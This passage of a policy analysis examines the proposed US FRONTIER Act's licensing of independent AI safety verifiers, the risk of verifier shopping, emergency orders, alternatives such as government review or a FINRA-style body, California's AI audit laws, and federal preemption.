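An applicant would submit a plan that sets out its tests, methods and qualified staff. To grant a licence, the under secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The under secretary could consult expert panels, and would have to revoke the licence if the verifier seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. AI changes so fast that almost any method will look dated within a year, so an official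 who disliked a strict verifier could use obsolescence as a pretext to revoke its licence.

The bill spells out conflict-of-interest rules for annual auditors but leaves the details for licensed verifiers to regulations, which is odd because verifiers make the more important judgment. A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The regulations for verifiers must cover where a verifier's money comes from and require it to check its own staff and leadership for conflicts.

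Which verifiers qualified would depend largely on how the under secretary read "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". A strict reading would exclude a verifier that got all its income from AI developers, even if no single client provided much of it. Accenture, which sells services based on Claude, might struggle to qualify. METR would find it easier, but it refuses money from AI companies and would have to change that policy or find someone else to pay.

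Licensing also costs money. According to IAPP, the June draft included $100 million a year for the government's testing centre to set standards and oversee verifiers. The July bill does not authorise this funding, and its fees on developers cover only the cost of registering them.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would study the market for verifiers every year. It would count them, assess whether they could meet demand, and report anything that threatened their independence. These studies would be a useful check, though there might be little to examine in the first one, because it would be due within a year of enactment and the licensing rules alone could take half that time.

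### Can a developer shop for a lenient verifier?

The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. The bill doesn't require developers to change verifiers periodically, and it doesn't stop them from replacing one after a critical report.

Developers could gain from this even if every verifier was honest. If a framework was so borderline that any competent verifier would have a 30% chance of approving it, a verifier assigned at random by the government would approve it 30% of the time. A developer that could first talk to five verifiers and learn how each was inclined would find at least one likely to approve about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). The calculation assumes that the verifiers' views are unrelated, which exaggerates the effect. But the bill lets each verifier propose its own methods, so their views will differ somewhat, and developers will learn whose methods suit them.

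Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verification, sees the choice as a strength. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that legislators can't write good technical rules fast enough, and that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill on verifiers, so Freedman is defending a design his group helped create. He is probably right that a single official test would soon be out of date. But firms compete to please whoever hires them, and developers may prefer a quick, friendly review to a thorough one.

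To deter leniency, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. How well this works depends on how often leniency is discovered. Suppose leniency brings a verifier an extra $10 million a year in contracts, and its licence is worth $100 million. If a lenient judgment has a 3% chance of being discovered in a given year, the expected loss is only $3 million. At 15%, the expected loss is $15 million, which is more than the verifier gains from leniency.

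Lawsuits would add little to this threat. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Such broad immunity makes sense because a single large claim would bankrupt almost any verifier, and few would enter the market without protection. But the immunity makes it more important for the Commerce Department to catch lenient verifiers before a catastrophe happens.

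### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. They worked with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, where the most polluting factories must get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The firm measures a factory's emissions and reports to the regulator. Each factory used to hire its own auditor.

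The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years. Under these rules, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians later repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny solid particles that damage the lungs. In repeat measurements, 59% exceeded it. The auditors therefore reported at most about one violation in eight, and many of their readings fell just below the legal limit.

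Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the cause was more likely the incentives than the auditors' character.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. It also tested audits of chimney emissions, which a technician can measure again to find out whether the auditor lied. No instrument can measure whether a safety framework is adequate, and a second verifier who disagrees with the first may simply have different views about risk.

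Part of an AI verifier's work can be checked by repeating it, though, as smoke measurements can. If a verifier reports that a model broke into a practice network in 2 of 50 attempts, another team can rerun the attempts. The bill already lets the under secretary order a fresh assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. If the Commerce Department did this for a random fifth of assessments, it would have something close to Gujarat's repeat measurements.

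Congress could copy the rest by charging developers a compulsory fee, paying verifiers from that fund and assigning each developer a verifier for, say, three years. Three years would give the verifier time to learn the company's systems. Random assignment would make little difference at first. If the government had licensed only three verifiers and two of them had worked for the developer, only one would be eligible. Central payment would still help, because even the only available verifier could write a critical report without risking its fee.

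### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that discovers such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could reject the advice.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. The Secretary would then rule on the request within 30 days, so the same official would investigate, issue the order and hear the objection.

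A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, but filing a case doesn't suspend it. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

Courts would have a much smaller role in provisional orders. No court could review one before the Secretary issued a final order, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days, about an eighth of its first year, then let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. A judge should be able to review the first order quickly, even though the bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts and requires the Secretary to send Congress each order within three days.

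The definition of catastrophe also sets a high threshold, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not justify an order unless officials feared that the agents would go on to do something far worse.

Developers would gain some protection in return, because the emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, which writes on AI law, criticised the government for an earlier intervention that relied on improvised and legally doubtful powers and gave the affected company no due process. It called for legislation to fix these problems. The bill would fix them, except that an official could still restrict a model by citing another reason, such as foreign policy.

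### Mandatory review by the government

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would make government review mandatory. The idea also has Republican support. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department programme for testing before putting them on the market.

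The great advantage of a government agency is that a developer can't choose its reviewer, threaten to hire another one or reduce its fee. The government can also bring in specialists with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, whom a private verifier may be unable to hire. And if testing is a condition of release, the developer has a strong reason to cooperate.

The main weakness of an agency is that review depends on one institution's competence and political independence. The American testing centre has had little money, has had three heads in 2026, and has been told to stop publishing its assessments. A mandate alone would not fix these problems. Government testers under pressure from the White House also can't look for other clients, as a private verifier could if one client put pressure on it.

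A queue could also form. If six developers each submitted five models a year and each review took four weeks, two government teams could complete only 26 of the 30 reviews needed each year. After two years, eight models would be waiting. Officials could hire a third team or, for less money, let some models through with a lighter review.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private nonprofit that regulates American brokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Members fund it, but they can't choose their inspectors or withhold fees after a bad inspection.

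An AI version could pay salaries close to those of the developers, which no government can easily do. It could also update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. Developers might be more candid with technically capable inspectors whom they trusted to protect their secrets. Compulsory membership would also prevent developers from shopping among verifiers, provided there was only one such body.

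The comparison with FINRA is weaker when it comes to the number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them can influence it much by complaining. An AI body might have six major members, including Hassabis's employer. If they shared its costs equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, and any two would provide a third. The members could also write rules that suited their own methods and were expensive for newcomers to follow.

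FINRA also has government backing. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't exercise that much power without government supervision. An AI body that could halt a model would need a similar supervisor. Congress would then have to decide how to insulate that supervisor, much as it would for a government reviewer.

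Even that arrangement can fail. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA had received several warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud years before the scheme collapsed but had not investigated them properly.

### What the states already require

States have moved faster than Congress, but California's three laws regulate outside reviewers without requiring developers to use them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Newsom signed the other two, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

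| | Must a developer hire an outsider? | Who approves the outsider? | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, but its framework must describe how it uses outside assessors | Nobody | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 813 | No | A state agency designates verifiers | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | No | Auditors must register with the same agency | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
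| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Yes, in the top two tiers | The Commerce Department licenses verifiers, but not annual auditors | Audits within a year of enactment; verifiers within a year of the first licence |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right, because an official reading a company's published framework can't tell whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run. A whistleblower might reveal a false claim, but a regulator shouldn't have to depend on one.

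SB 813 is meant to build up a supply of good verifiers first. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the final law, under which an existing agency will consider each applicant's expertise, finances and independence. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have relied on a new state commission instead of an existing agency.

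A developer has some reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. This may attract careful companies more than careless ones, which would do better not to create a record of their faults. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, but the law's success will depend on companies choosing to take part.

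AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't review its own work or have a business relationship with the company it audits that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Its staff can't audit a subject they had material responsibility for at that company in the previous 12 months, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards. Unfortunately, legislators dropped this ban, and the hope of a later job can make an auditor more lenient.

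The law lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry. But the law only requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, so customers and regulators may never see it.

Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act follow the general approach of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. These laws therefore let companies design their own safeguards but require them to disclose evidence, and give government bodies the means to check it.

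The report gives advice on details of the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. These details matter because a vague framework gives an auditor almost nothing to check. Ziosi and her co-writers regard SB 53 as a first step, and think California also needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

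The writers' careers also illustrate the shortage of unconnected specialists. By the time Carnegie published the report, one writer had joined the California office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and a third worked at Transluce. One of the report's advisers had moved to OpenAI. California's rules on conflicts of interest will have to allow for such moves.

### What federal preemption would remove

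The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws this provision targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

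SB 813 and most of AB 1405 might survive, because they regulate auditors and place few obligations on developers. But they would matter less if developers had to hire federally licensed verifiers.

A single national rule has advantages for developers and the public. A company facing one strict review can put its best people on it, and verifiers, which are scarce, can spend their time testing models instead of writing three versions of the same report. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, state and international rules already share several basic requirements, including a published safety framework, so a federal standard could build on them. Federal rules would also be stricter than California's in some respects. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while the bill allows 72 hours.

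Because the bill sets no later start date for preemption, states would lose their powers at enactment, but developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Commerce Department issued its first licence that September, a very large developer could wait until September 2028 to retain a verifier, whose first report might not arrive until March 2029. If the department never licensed anyone, the duty to retain a verifier would never begin. Congress could avoid this gap by letting state laws stand until the matching federal duty takes effect.

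State attorneys general could still receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the federal law. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, and a federal settlement could end it permanently. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore bring a weak case, settle it cheaply, and protect the company from a stronger case in California.
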